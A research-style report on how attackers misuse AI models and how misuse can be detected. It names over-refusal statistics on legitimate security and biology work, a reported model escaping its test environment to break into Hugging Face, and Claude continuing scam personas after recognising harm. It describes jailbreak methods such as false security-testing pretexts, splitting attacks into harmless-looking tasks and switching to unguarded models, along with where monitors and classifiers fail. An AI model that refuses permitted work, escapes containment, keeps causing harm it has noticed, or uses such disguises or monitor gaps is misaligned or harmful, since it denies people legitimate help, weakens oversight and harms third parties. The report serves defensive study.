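| Operators of Hephaestus, an automated hacking toolkit | As small tasks for more than a dozen separate agents | Little or none found | Break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia |

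In the Brazilian case, the model asked for written permission before one attack, but in other conversations it accepted a short claim of ownership and went on to test passwords. Some of the user's work looked like genuine consulting.

Anthropic, by contrast, studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that technical skill no longer separated low-risk from high-risk users. They differed in orchestration, meaning how well they coordinated AI systems to carry out an attack. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* similarly concludes from Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

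The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Coordinating a group of AI agents takes skill, which the most capable people in the Talos logs had. Anthropic also chose its September cases because they were notable, while Talos studied people who had left their files exposed. Not all of the small actors Anthropic described were beginners. CyberScoop attributes one operation, a round-the-clock search for new software flaws, to two Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic describes a larger group in which two operators were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company.

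### A spying campaign presented as security testing

The best-known case of attackers disguising their requests as work is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. This combination of a false purpose and divided work resembles the July study more closely than a simple claim of permission does.

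The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because of its volume and persistence, and banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

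Getting past Claude's refusals evidently didn't guarantee accurate help. Claude sometimes reported obtaining login details that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's report doesn't name the victims or reproduce any of the conversations. It also omits the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would help other security teams look for the same intruders. The 80% to 90% estimate rests on the speed and volume of requests, and Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. The company also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI for defence and ends the report by urging security teams to use it.

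The pretext is one of the more credible parts of the account because Anthropic could read what the operators typed. Attributing the campaign to the Chinese state requires much more inference, and Anthropic hasn't published the evidence behind it.

Anthropic's September 2026 report met the same objection. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the company had again made claims nobody could verify and that the media had repeated them without questioning them. The complaint is less fair to this report, because Anthropic lists web domains and network addresses for several cases. Some of its findings also overlap with outside work, including a Microsoft report from July on attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. Still, readers see very few of the conversations, so they mostly have to take Anthropic's word for how the disguises worked.

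### Refused when asked openly

One case in the September report comes close to Kumar and Maple's comparison. An Iranian actor used free Claude accounts to develop malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the actor later split the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks across smaller sessions.

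This case is better evidence than a log of only disguised requests, because the same person pursued the same aims both openly and in disguise. But Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Even a 90% refusal rate may not stop someone who keeps asking. If each open request had an independent 10% chance of success, then after k requests:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

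If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 65% after ten requests. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse a similar one for the same reason. But someone using a free account loses very little when a request is refused.

Two other Iranian units, which Anthropic links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies, used Claude to build surveillance tools. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but many requests for the software itself got past the safeguards. This resembles the contrast between chat and code in the July research, although many of the requests in that research did not involve software.

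Weapons developers hid their purposes too. A China-based actor working on an anti-torpedo system claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. A group in northern Yemen concealed what its guidance software was for and split the work across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group later test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

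Hiding the purpose doesn't always prevent the model from noticing harm. A China-based company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, and they talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, including in exchanges with people who were seriously ill or in acute distress, but Claude stayed in character. Researchers have studied the same split, between detecting harm and refusing, inside smaller models.

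In a November 2025 threat report, Google described attackers who posed as students in a hacking competition or as cybersecurity researchers to get information that Gemini would otherwise have withheld. In one exchange, Gemini declined to identify weaknesses on a compromised system. According to Google, the attacker then said the request was part of a competition, got useful information, and kept using the same pretext for several weeks.

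Gemini had refused the same person just before, so this exchange is better evidence of cause and effect than most of the Talos logs. But it is a single example, and a model can give different answers to similar requests by chance.

Attackers may also need to do less of the disguising themselves. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reports that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to systems of several AI agents. Such a system can divide a job automatically, as Hephaestus and the spying group's software did, so each agent receives only a small part of the job even if the operator never meant to hide anything.

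None of these reports shows what share of attackers use a work pretext. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse". An attacker whose pretext was good enough to escape notice wouldn't appear in any company's report.

### Switching to a model that won't refuse

Some attackers respond to a refusal by changing models. A Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model objected, and the attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, one without safeguards, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the attacker's AI agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

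Getting past the first model's safeguards would have helped this attacker little, because the unguarded model was good enough. But attackers put effort into persuading guarded models, which suggests that they often expect better results from them, although convenience may also be a reason. According to Anthropic, one Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

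Switching between models can also be automatic. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life scientists covert access to AI models in countries where the company offers no service. The platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the developer then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. The developer had presented this change as a way to reduce over-refusal, and that work pretext helped get Claude to write much of the code for bypassing its own refusals.

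Switching models often means getting weaker help. In a separate case, a researcher outside the United States used Claude to plan risky experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's filters on its stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the four models in the July study. Anthropic estimates that these older or smaller models gave limited, mostly clerical help, much less than its more capable models would have given. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

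## Can software detect a harmful purpose spread over a whole session?

Software can often detect a harmful purpose spread over a session if it reads the whole session or the files the agent has written. False alarms are the harder problem. Harmful sessions are rare, so a detector that is wrong about 1% of harmless ones will mostly flag innocent people. No one appears to have published a test of any detector on the July material, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

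### Why a filter on single messages misses it

A typical filter gives each message a score for how harmful it looks and blocks any message that reaches a threshold. Let sᵢ be the score of message i, S the score of the session read as a whole, and θ the threshold. The filter misses a harmful session when

every sᵢ < θ, but S ≥ θ

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the same situation in terms of what the requests achieve. A user splits a harmful goal h into requests q₁ to qₖ that together accomplish h, though no single request does.

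In a made-up example, a school gives pupils a homework assistant that must not write their essays. The assistant's filter blocks any request that scores 7 or more out of 10.

| Request | Score |
|---|---|
| Suggest an argument for my essay | 1 |
| Write a sample paragraph on one point | 3 |
| Write a sample paragraph on another point | 3 |
| Write a sample paragraph on a further point | 3 |
| Suggest a closing sentence | 2 |
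| Whole session | 9 |

The filter blocks nothing, and the pupil leaves with a finished essay. A threshold of 3 would stop this pupil but also everyone who wants to see one sample paragraph. Adding up the scores doesn't help either, because they come to 12, the same total as a dozen grammar questions that score 1 each, so the detector has to judge how the parts of the session fit together.

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this argument. They define an action's security by its context, including who asked for it, what the task is and what the agent has already done. A check that examines only a command to delete a file can't distinguish routine clean-up from sabotage. But they also treat some aims, such as making a biological weapon, as forbidden in every context.

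That exception matters for the July study, where the purpose was spread over the session but each harmful answer was complete. Someone who opened the file would recognise a guide to smuggling cash without knowing how it got there. When attackers split a job into small technical tasks, as in the spying campaign that Anthropic reported, there may be no such file. A detector that works on one kind of attack could fail on the other.

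### Inspecting what the agent writes

Kumar and Maple propose, but did not test, three defences: inspecting the files an agent writes, judging the session as a whole, and treating certain justifications for sensitive material as warning signs. They expect the three to work best together and consider none of them complete.

For file inspection, the closest measurement is by Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*. Their detector ignores the user's messages and reads only what the assistant produced, so a false claim about the purpose should make little difference to it. Experts first list the components that a type of attack requires. A language model then marks each component as present (1) or absent (0) in each session, and the detector keeps a running total for each user:

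session A: 1 0 0 1

session B: 0 1 0 0

user's total: 1 1 0 1

This user has three of the four components. The detector raises an alarm once the share of components passes a set level. Harmless sessions in between add zero, so they don't lower the total.

Isak and Dressman compared this method with two others on 336 cases, drawing some of the harmless ones from real ChatGPT conversations.

| Method | Harmful cases caught | Alarms that were correct |
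|---|---|---|
| Judge each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judge the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

The percentages fit an even split of 168 harmful and 168 harmless cases. If so, Magnet caught 126 of the harmful cases and the 20-message method caught 121, a difference too small to matter. Both did far better than judging sessions one at a time. Magnet wrongly flagged 6 of the 168 harmless cases, or 3.6%. Isak and Dressman say it needs a moderate amount of computing.

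The test covered only two kinds of attack, and the method works only on attacks whose components experts have already listed. The July requests covered dozens of subjects, so the method would need many lists. But the July answers were complete, so a simpler inspection of each file might have been enough.

The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that coding tools concentrate on restricting file operations and commands rather than filtering prompts, and that all of them have only partial monitoring. These restrictions mainly protect a user's computer from an agent that has gone wrong. They offer little protection when the user is the adversary and the agent is only writing text into the user's own project.

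### Judging the session as a whole

Pramod and colleagues at Oxford built a set of about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In 582 of them, a user reaches a harmful goal through a series of harmless-looking requests, usually about seven. The set also includes harmless counterparts to these. The researchers had language models read the transcripts as they unfolded and rate how suspicious they were from 1 to 10.

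The results below are for one small open model, Gemma 4 26B, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. A flag counts as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the goal is complete, typically a stretch of about ten messages.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful transcripts caught | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 78% | 33% |
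| The purpose of the whole conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages extracted from the conversation so far | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed transcripts from 22% to 4%. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no harm in itself. A company might accept early flags, since the user keeps whatever the agent has written before the flag is raised. But an early flag gives a reviewer little evidence to judge, and it interrupts people whose next request would have been harmless.

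The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each column using the same transcripts they scored. With thresholds fixed in advance, the well-timed share fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Another of their tests used conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the harm appeared. On most of the models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations. A flag therefore doesn't show that the user got anything harmful, but it may identify someone who asked for it, which could be useful to a company that reviews accounts.

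One small model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of their tools. Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score on the set does not show how a monitor would do against a deliberate adversary. The 96% probably shows that reading the whole session helps, rather than what rate to expect in Copilot.

Reading everything also costs more. If a monitor rereads a session of n equally long messages from the start each time one arrives, it reads

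1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

messages in total. For a session of 40 messages, that is 820 instead of 40, about 20 times as many. Storing the results of earlier reading avoids much of this work, and so does running the expensive check only when a cheap one finds something suspicious.

A session-level monitor retains no information after the session ends. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* argues that detectors need a memory that lasts across conversations. Its example is a group that used language models at each step of applying for remote jobs under false identities. Help with a CV or an interview answer looks innocent, and only someone who can see all the steps can recognize the fraud.

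### Reading the request together with the answer

A harmful answer can look harmless without the question. Anthropic's earlier filters used one classifier for the request and another for the answer alone, and they missed some of these answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a replacement that checks the answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes it.

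Paid testers looked for jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Live queries refused |
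|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Internal-activity detector first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems in the table together allowed 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier system's rate, but 8 is too few to rank them against each other. The drop in compute is much clearer, since only about 5.5% of traffic in the last system reached the more compute-intensive classifier.

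The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them. That figure includes any correct refusals, so the false alarm rate can't be higher than 0.05%.

These classifiers cover only a narrow set of very serious harms, which probably makes a low rate easier to achieve. They would be unlikely to flag a request about harassment or smuggled cash. The method suits coding agents because text an agent puts in a file is still text the model wrote. A company could train a classifier on a wider range of harms, but the boundary between harmful and harmless would be much less clear than it is for nerve agents.

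### Reading the model's internal activity

The first stage in Anthropic's last system is a probe, a small detector that reads the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

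Google DeepMind has tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model they asked to judge the same prompts. A probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model.

| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
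| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless single questions about security | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | Wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Single requests for help with an attack | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Both detectors did worse on conversations than on single prompts. The probe missed about a quarter of the conversations that turned harmful, the type closest to the July job. It also flagged about one in nine harmless conversations about security. Judging by the percentages, that last figure appears to come from only 61 conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

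Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash worked better than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini. It isn't clear whether these include the Gemini models in Copilot. Even if they do, the probes in the paper read only the user's input and check only for cyberattacks, so they would have been poorly suited to most of the July requests.

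Kumar and Maple's idea of treating some justifications as warning signs has a counterpart in *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to separate a request's goal from its framing, which is how the user presents it. They wrote thousands of prompts that kept one fixed while varying the other, and trained a small network to split a model's internal activity into a part for each.

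Their detector analyzes only the framing part. It learns what harmless framings look like from about 1,200 examples and flags any prompt whose framing is unusually far from them, so in principle it can catch a disguised request on a new subject. On eight open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, the better of its two versions classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier method. Training took a few hours on one graphics processor.

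The method does not separate framing from goal well. In Llama 3 8B, differences in goal explained 18% of the variation in the framing part, nearly as much as the 22% explained by differences in framing. Farzam and colleagues also set the threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, which is far too many for a product with millions of users. They tested single prompts, so it is unknown whether the method would detect a purpose that emerges over an hour of programming. Honest developers also give unusual reasons for unusual work, and Kumar and Maple say that how to avoid flagging them is an unsolved problem.

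### Training the model on agent tasks

A developer could instead train the model to refuse during long jobs, using examples in which the harm appears only after many ordinary steps. This would directly address the possible gap in safety training, without a separate detector or any added cost to run the model. The examples would have to include harmless jobs that look similar, or the model might just learn to refuse more often.

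The retraining results described earlier are encouraging, especially Yong and Bach's, where 50 examples restored refusals, but those were short requests to a small model. No one seems to have published measurements of how much such training reduces harmful answers in long programming jobs, or how many legitimate jobs it disrupts. Kramár and colleagues are working on detectors because they consider current training methods too easy to defeat to rely on alone.

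### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million sessions are harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

share of alarms that are correct = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would have to open about 106 flagged sessions to find one harmful one. If the company automatically blocked every flagged session, it would interrupt 9,999 innocent ones to stop 95 harmful ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 innocent sessions.

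Here is what the measured rates would mean for the same million sessions:

| Detector | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation monitor (Pramod and colleagues) | 96 | up to 99,990 |
| Magnet (Isak and Dressman) | 75 | about 35,700 |
| Probe (Kramár and colleagues) | 74 | about 7,000 |
| Probe and classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | Not comparable | up to 500 |

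The comparison is rough because the tests counted different things (prompts, conversations or users) and looked for different harms. A test set can also be misleading if harmful cases are much more common in it than in real use. In the Magnet row, about 95% of alarms were correct when half the cases were harmful, but only about 0.2% would be correct if one case in 10,000 were harmful.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the harm is. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) puts the rate of harassment at 0.88% of live traffic. At that rate, the illustrative detector would raise 8,360 correct alarms and 9,912 false ones in a million sessions, so nearly half would be correct. For rarer and more serious harms, a larger share would be false, though a company may be willing to check more false alarms to find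 them.

A second check can greatly increase the share of flagged sessions that are harmful. If a second detector with the same error rates examined the 10,094 flagged sessions and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 90 harmful sessions and 100 harmless ones would remain, few enough for people to review. Real detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that the judgements of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two classifiers, which is a good reason to combine different types of detector.

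The company's response to an alarm matters as much as the rate of false alarms. Sending a session to a slower check takes a little computing time, while suspending an account can stop someone's work. Security professionals would get more than their share of false alarms, judging by the probe's results on harmless conversations about security.

### Who should build the detectors

In Copilot, no single company has everything a detector might need. Only the model's maker can read the model's internal activity, while GitHub and Microsoft have the finished files, the results of running them and the customer's account.

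| Defence | What it requires | Best placed to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting files | The project as it stands after edits | Tool maker |
| Judging a whole session | The conversation and the agent's actions | Tool maker, or model maker if it receives the full history |
| Adding up outputs across sessions | Records for each customer | Tool maker |
| Reading request and answer together | The text of both | Either |
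| Reading internal activity | Access to the running model | Model maker |
| Training on agent tasks | The model's weights | Model maker |

The model maker could do more than the table suggests, because the model generates everything an agent writes into a file. Anthropic could therefore check the text of a harmful guide as Claude wrote it, whatever GitHub did with it afterwards. But if Anthropic keeps no data under its agreement with GitHub, it couldn't easily connect that guide with what the customer did the week before. The strongest arrangement would probably be for the model maker to check text as the model writes it and warn GitHub, which could compare the warning with the files and the account's history.

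GitHub's public card for Copilot Chat lists only two safety components. One is a content filter, described as operating "when enabled". The other checks whether suggested code matches public code, which is mainly a copyright matter. Neither description mentions reading a whole session or inspecting a finished project. GitHub also says it monitors models in use through error rates, response times and aggregate usage patterns, which probably wouldn't reveal one customer's harmful project.

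Responses from models that organisations connect themselves also pass through GitHub's systems, so GitHub could apply one standard to every model, including those whose makers do little checking. GitHub doesn't say whether it does.

Responsibility is also divided when an outsider finds a flaw. GitHub's bug bounty rules cover several Copilot products, including its command-line agent, but not the chat panel in Visual Studio Code that Kumar and Maple tested. Microsoft owns that panel, and GitHub directs reports about it to Microsoft's programme.

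GitHub wouldn't reward most jailbreaks, even for the products it covers. It excludes off-topic conversations, as well as reports which show only that outside content influenced Copilot's output, unless there is a concrete security impact such as access to another customer's data. These rules make sense for ordinary security flaws, where the victim is usually the company or another customer. But in a workflow-level jailbreak, the user stays within their own account and project, and the potential victims are people outside the system.

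Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks through a bounty programme run with HackerOne, a company that organises such schemes. The testers in Cunningham and colleagues' study took part in this programme. Its target was jailbreaks that worked across a fixed set of questions about weapons of mass destruction. A method that got Claude to write a ransomware tool or a smuggling guide as part of a programming job would not have met that target, even if it worked reliably.

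## How can an honest professional be told from someone pretending to be one?

A model usually can't tell an honest professional from someone pretending to be one by the wording of a request alone. A criminal could send the same request as a security tester who asks for a working attack on a server, a virologist who asks what makes a virus spread, or an AI safety researcher who asks for harmful answers to use as test material. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a checked identity or a client's written permission, is harder to fake, but it doesn't show what a person with genuine credentials intends to do.

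The pretext in the July study was testing AI models for safety, which is legitimate work. It was also roughly true, since Kumar and Maple were doing such testing. A model that recognized the material as harmful and refused would have turned away real safety researchers, but a criminal using the same script would presumably have received the same answers they did.

### What refusing too much costs

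Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web, citing a Wall Street Journal report. This was probably the outbreak aboard the cruise ship MV Hondius, covered in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (Stobbe, 2026). The agency ended its response in late June, according to a briefing transcript (CDC, 2026). The Next Web's article has only one sentence on the case and doesn't include what the researchers asked or how long the block lasted, so it is unclear whether the block slowed anyone down.

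*Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* is a much weaker source, but it describes something similar. In it, a forum user, pell, reported that Claude Opus 4.7's filters paused a chat after a one-line question about developing a hantavirus vaccine. According to the notice, the filters sometimes pause normal, safe chats, and the user could continue with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model.

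An AI model can refuse to help a security team in the middle of an attack. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes one such refusal in July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, delayed the company's response. Most security teams couldn't have switched as quickly, because they don't run models themselves.

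Talos advises security teams to measure how often models refuse them and to prepare a fallback. That is sensible, but a refusal rate counts mistaken and correct refusals together. A team would learn more by also recording what each refused task was for and how long the refusal delayed the work.

### How often models refuse honest work

Three studies measured the problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents routine biology tasks adapted from published research. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests for help designing proteins.

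| Study | Models | Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Three from 2024 | 2,390 defenders' prompts | 12.2% overall, 6.6–19.5% by model |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 16 combinations of model and agent software | 61 routine biology tasks | 7–74% |
| Weidener and colleagues | 19 | 141 protein-design prompts at three levels of risk | 0.1–94.6% |

In the security competition, the models most often refused the work that defenders need most. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading system logs. Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals too. The models they tested are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how today's models behave. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders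 were still facing high refusal rates.

The biology results are more troubling because agents that refused more tasks didn't necessarily catch more of the dangerous ones. Wintermute and colleagues also wrote 46 tasks that concealed a hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that could be identified as toxic only from an attached data file. The agents refused between 1% and 62% of these. Nearly every combination of model and software refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. One routine task involved designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which is similar to antivenom research.

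Most of these refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had examined the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%. A filter that reacts to words such as "toxin" will stop the antivenom researcher but miss someone who puts the toxin in a file without using the word. When the researchers asked agents to judge the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok detected slightly more of the hazards, up to 19.6% compared with 13%, though few of the runs were usable.

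Weidener and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the target protein, so that it was benign, borderline or dual-use. To measure how well each model distinguished between risk levels, they used a statistic called Youden's J, which in this setting amounts to:

J = share of riskier prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts.

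But a high J isn't necessarily good. One of the dual-use prompts asks for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of a treatment. Wintermute and colleagues likewise don't claim that an ideal agent would accept all their routine tasks. Both teams work for biotechnology companies, which have reason to want fewer refusals.

Better safeguards don't have to block more honest work. *BioTIER* (2026), which covers 52 models, concludes that a model can refuse more of the most dangerous biology questions without refusing more questions about biology in general. Most models answered the large majority of harmless questions, but most also gave substantive answers to some of the dangerous ones.

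### Taking the user's word

The easiest approach is to believe what people say about their jobs, but attackers exploit this. In the logs that Cisco Talos collected, an unverified claim of ownership or permission was often enough to get the model to help.

Distrusting such claims causes problems too. In the competition prompts, the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or a defensive purpose, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest the models had learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks.

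The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The researchers describe rephrasing refused prompts, some of which might have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes. Their most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts that contained both a claim of permission and a word such as "exploit", is based on only about ten prompts, judging by the other percentages in the study.

A little arithmetic helps to explain why a model can't solve the problem by trusting or distrusting claims:

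honest requests per attacker's request, after a claim = the same ratio before it × (share of honest requests with the claim / share of attackers' requests with it)

About 6% of the competition prompts contained such a claim. Suppose that honest requests contain it at the same rate, that half of attackers' requests do, and that there are 1,000 honest requests for each one from an attacker. Then there are 1,000 × 0.06/0.5 = 120 honest requests with the claim for each one from an attacker. The claim is a warning sign, but 120 out of 121 requests containing it would be honest, so a model that refused them all would mostly be refusing professionals.

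Evidence that is hard for attackers to produce raises the ratio of honest professionals to attackers. If 90% of honest professionals could pass an identity check but only 5% of attackers could, the ratio would rise from 1,000 to 1 before the check to 18,000 to 1 among those who passed. These percentages are invented, and no company appears to have published real ones.

### Giving part of the help

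A model can also answer in general terms or help with only the safer part of a task. Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 leading models tended to hedge on dual-use prompts but still help, which a count of refusals misses. Hedging is a weak safeguard if the answer still contains the useful details, so Kumar and Maple counted such answers as successes for the attacker.

General advice may be almost worthless to an honest expert. A defender who asks what a piece of malware does and gets a paragraph on good security habits still has to do the analysis. Switching the chat to an older model, an option in Claude's notice on the vaccine question, has the same drawback for harder work.

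A more promising version restricts the form of the output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run a powerful model in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a security alert or a suggested patch. The customer can't instruct the model directly, and so has no conversation in which to steer it towards writing an attack. One of these products, Claude Security, scans a company's code and reports each weakness with a severity rating, and a person must approve every patch.

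This removes most of the need to judge the customer's honesty, but a list of weaknesses is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic says the product scans code the customer owns, but doesn't explain in the announcement how it checks ownership. Anyone can have a copy of open-source software. The approach also works only when the finished work is much safer than the knowledge behind it. That is true of a patch, but many biologists need the method itself.

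### Checking who the user is

OpenAI and Anthropic now check the identity of security professionals before relaxing some safeguards for them. OpenAI's programme, which started in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. Anthropic reorganised its programme into three levels in October, according to *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

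| Level | Who can apply | Intended work | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals, companies, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | None given |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses only | Advanced security tests, research on vulnerabilities | None given |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
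| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | None; reviewed with the US government |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A company's own team must show more, including evidence of its security programme and its testers' skills. No level of access permits extortion, mass destruction of data or attacks that flood a service with traffic.

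Membership doesn't remove every safeguard. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue members, so independent researchers generally can't get fewer refusals on the company's newest models. Anthropic offers its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, at every membership level, with different safeguards at each. It also warns members that its models may still refuse permitted work.

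The best published result comes from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The company gave its models advanced security requests, such as ones about bypassing a login or gaining extra privileges on a system, and counted how often they helped:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
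| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the separate filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, but this made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused them. OpenAI had to train a different model to raise compliance from 2% to 95%. So checking a customer's identity achieves little for this kind of work unless the model behaves differently for verified customers. The test used the hardest requests, which OpenAI intends for Red, so Blue may help much more with everyday defence. Lifting the filters for verified scientists might also have a larger effect in Wintermute and colleagues' biology tests, where filters caused most refusals.

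The test measured only the benefit to approved users. An impostor who got into Daybreak Red would presumably find GPT-5.6-Cyber just as helpful. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejects, how many members it has caught misusing their access, or how many honest applicants it has wrongly turned away. OpenAI says in its application form for organisations that it doesn't expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

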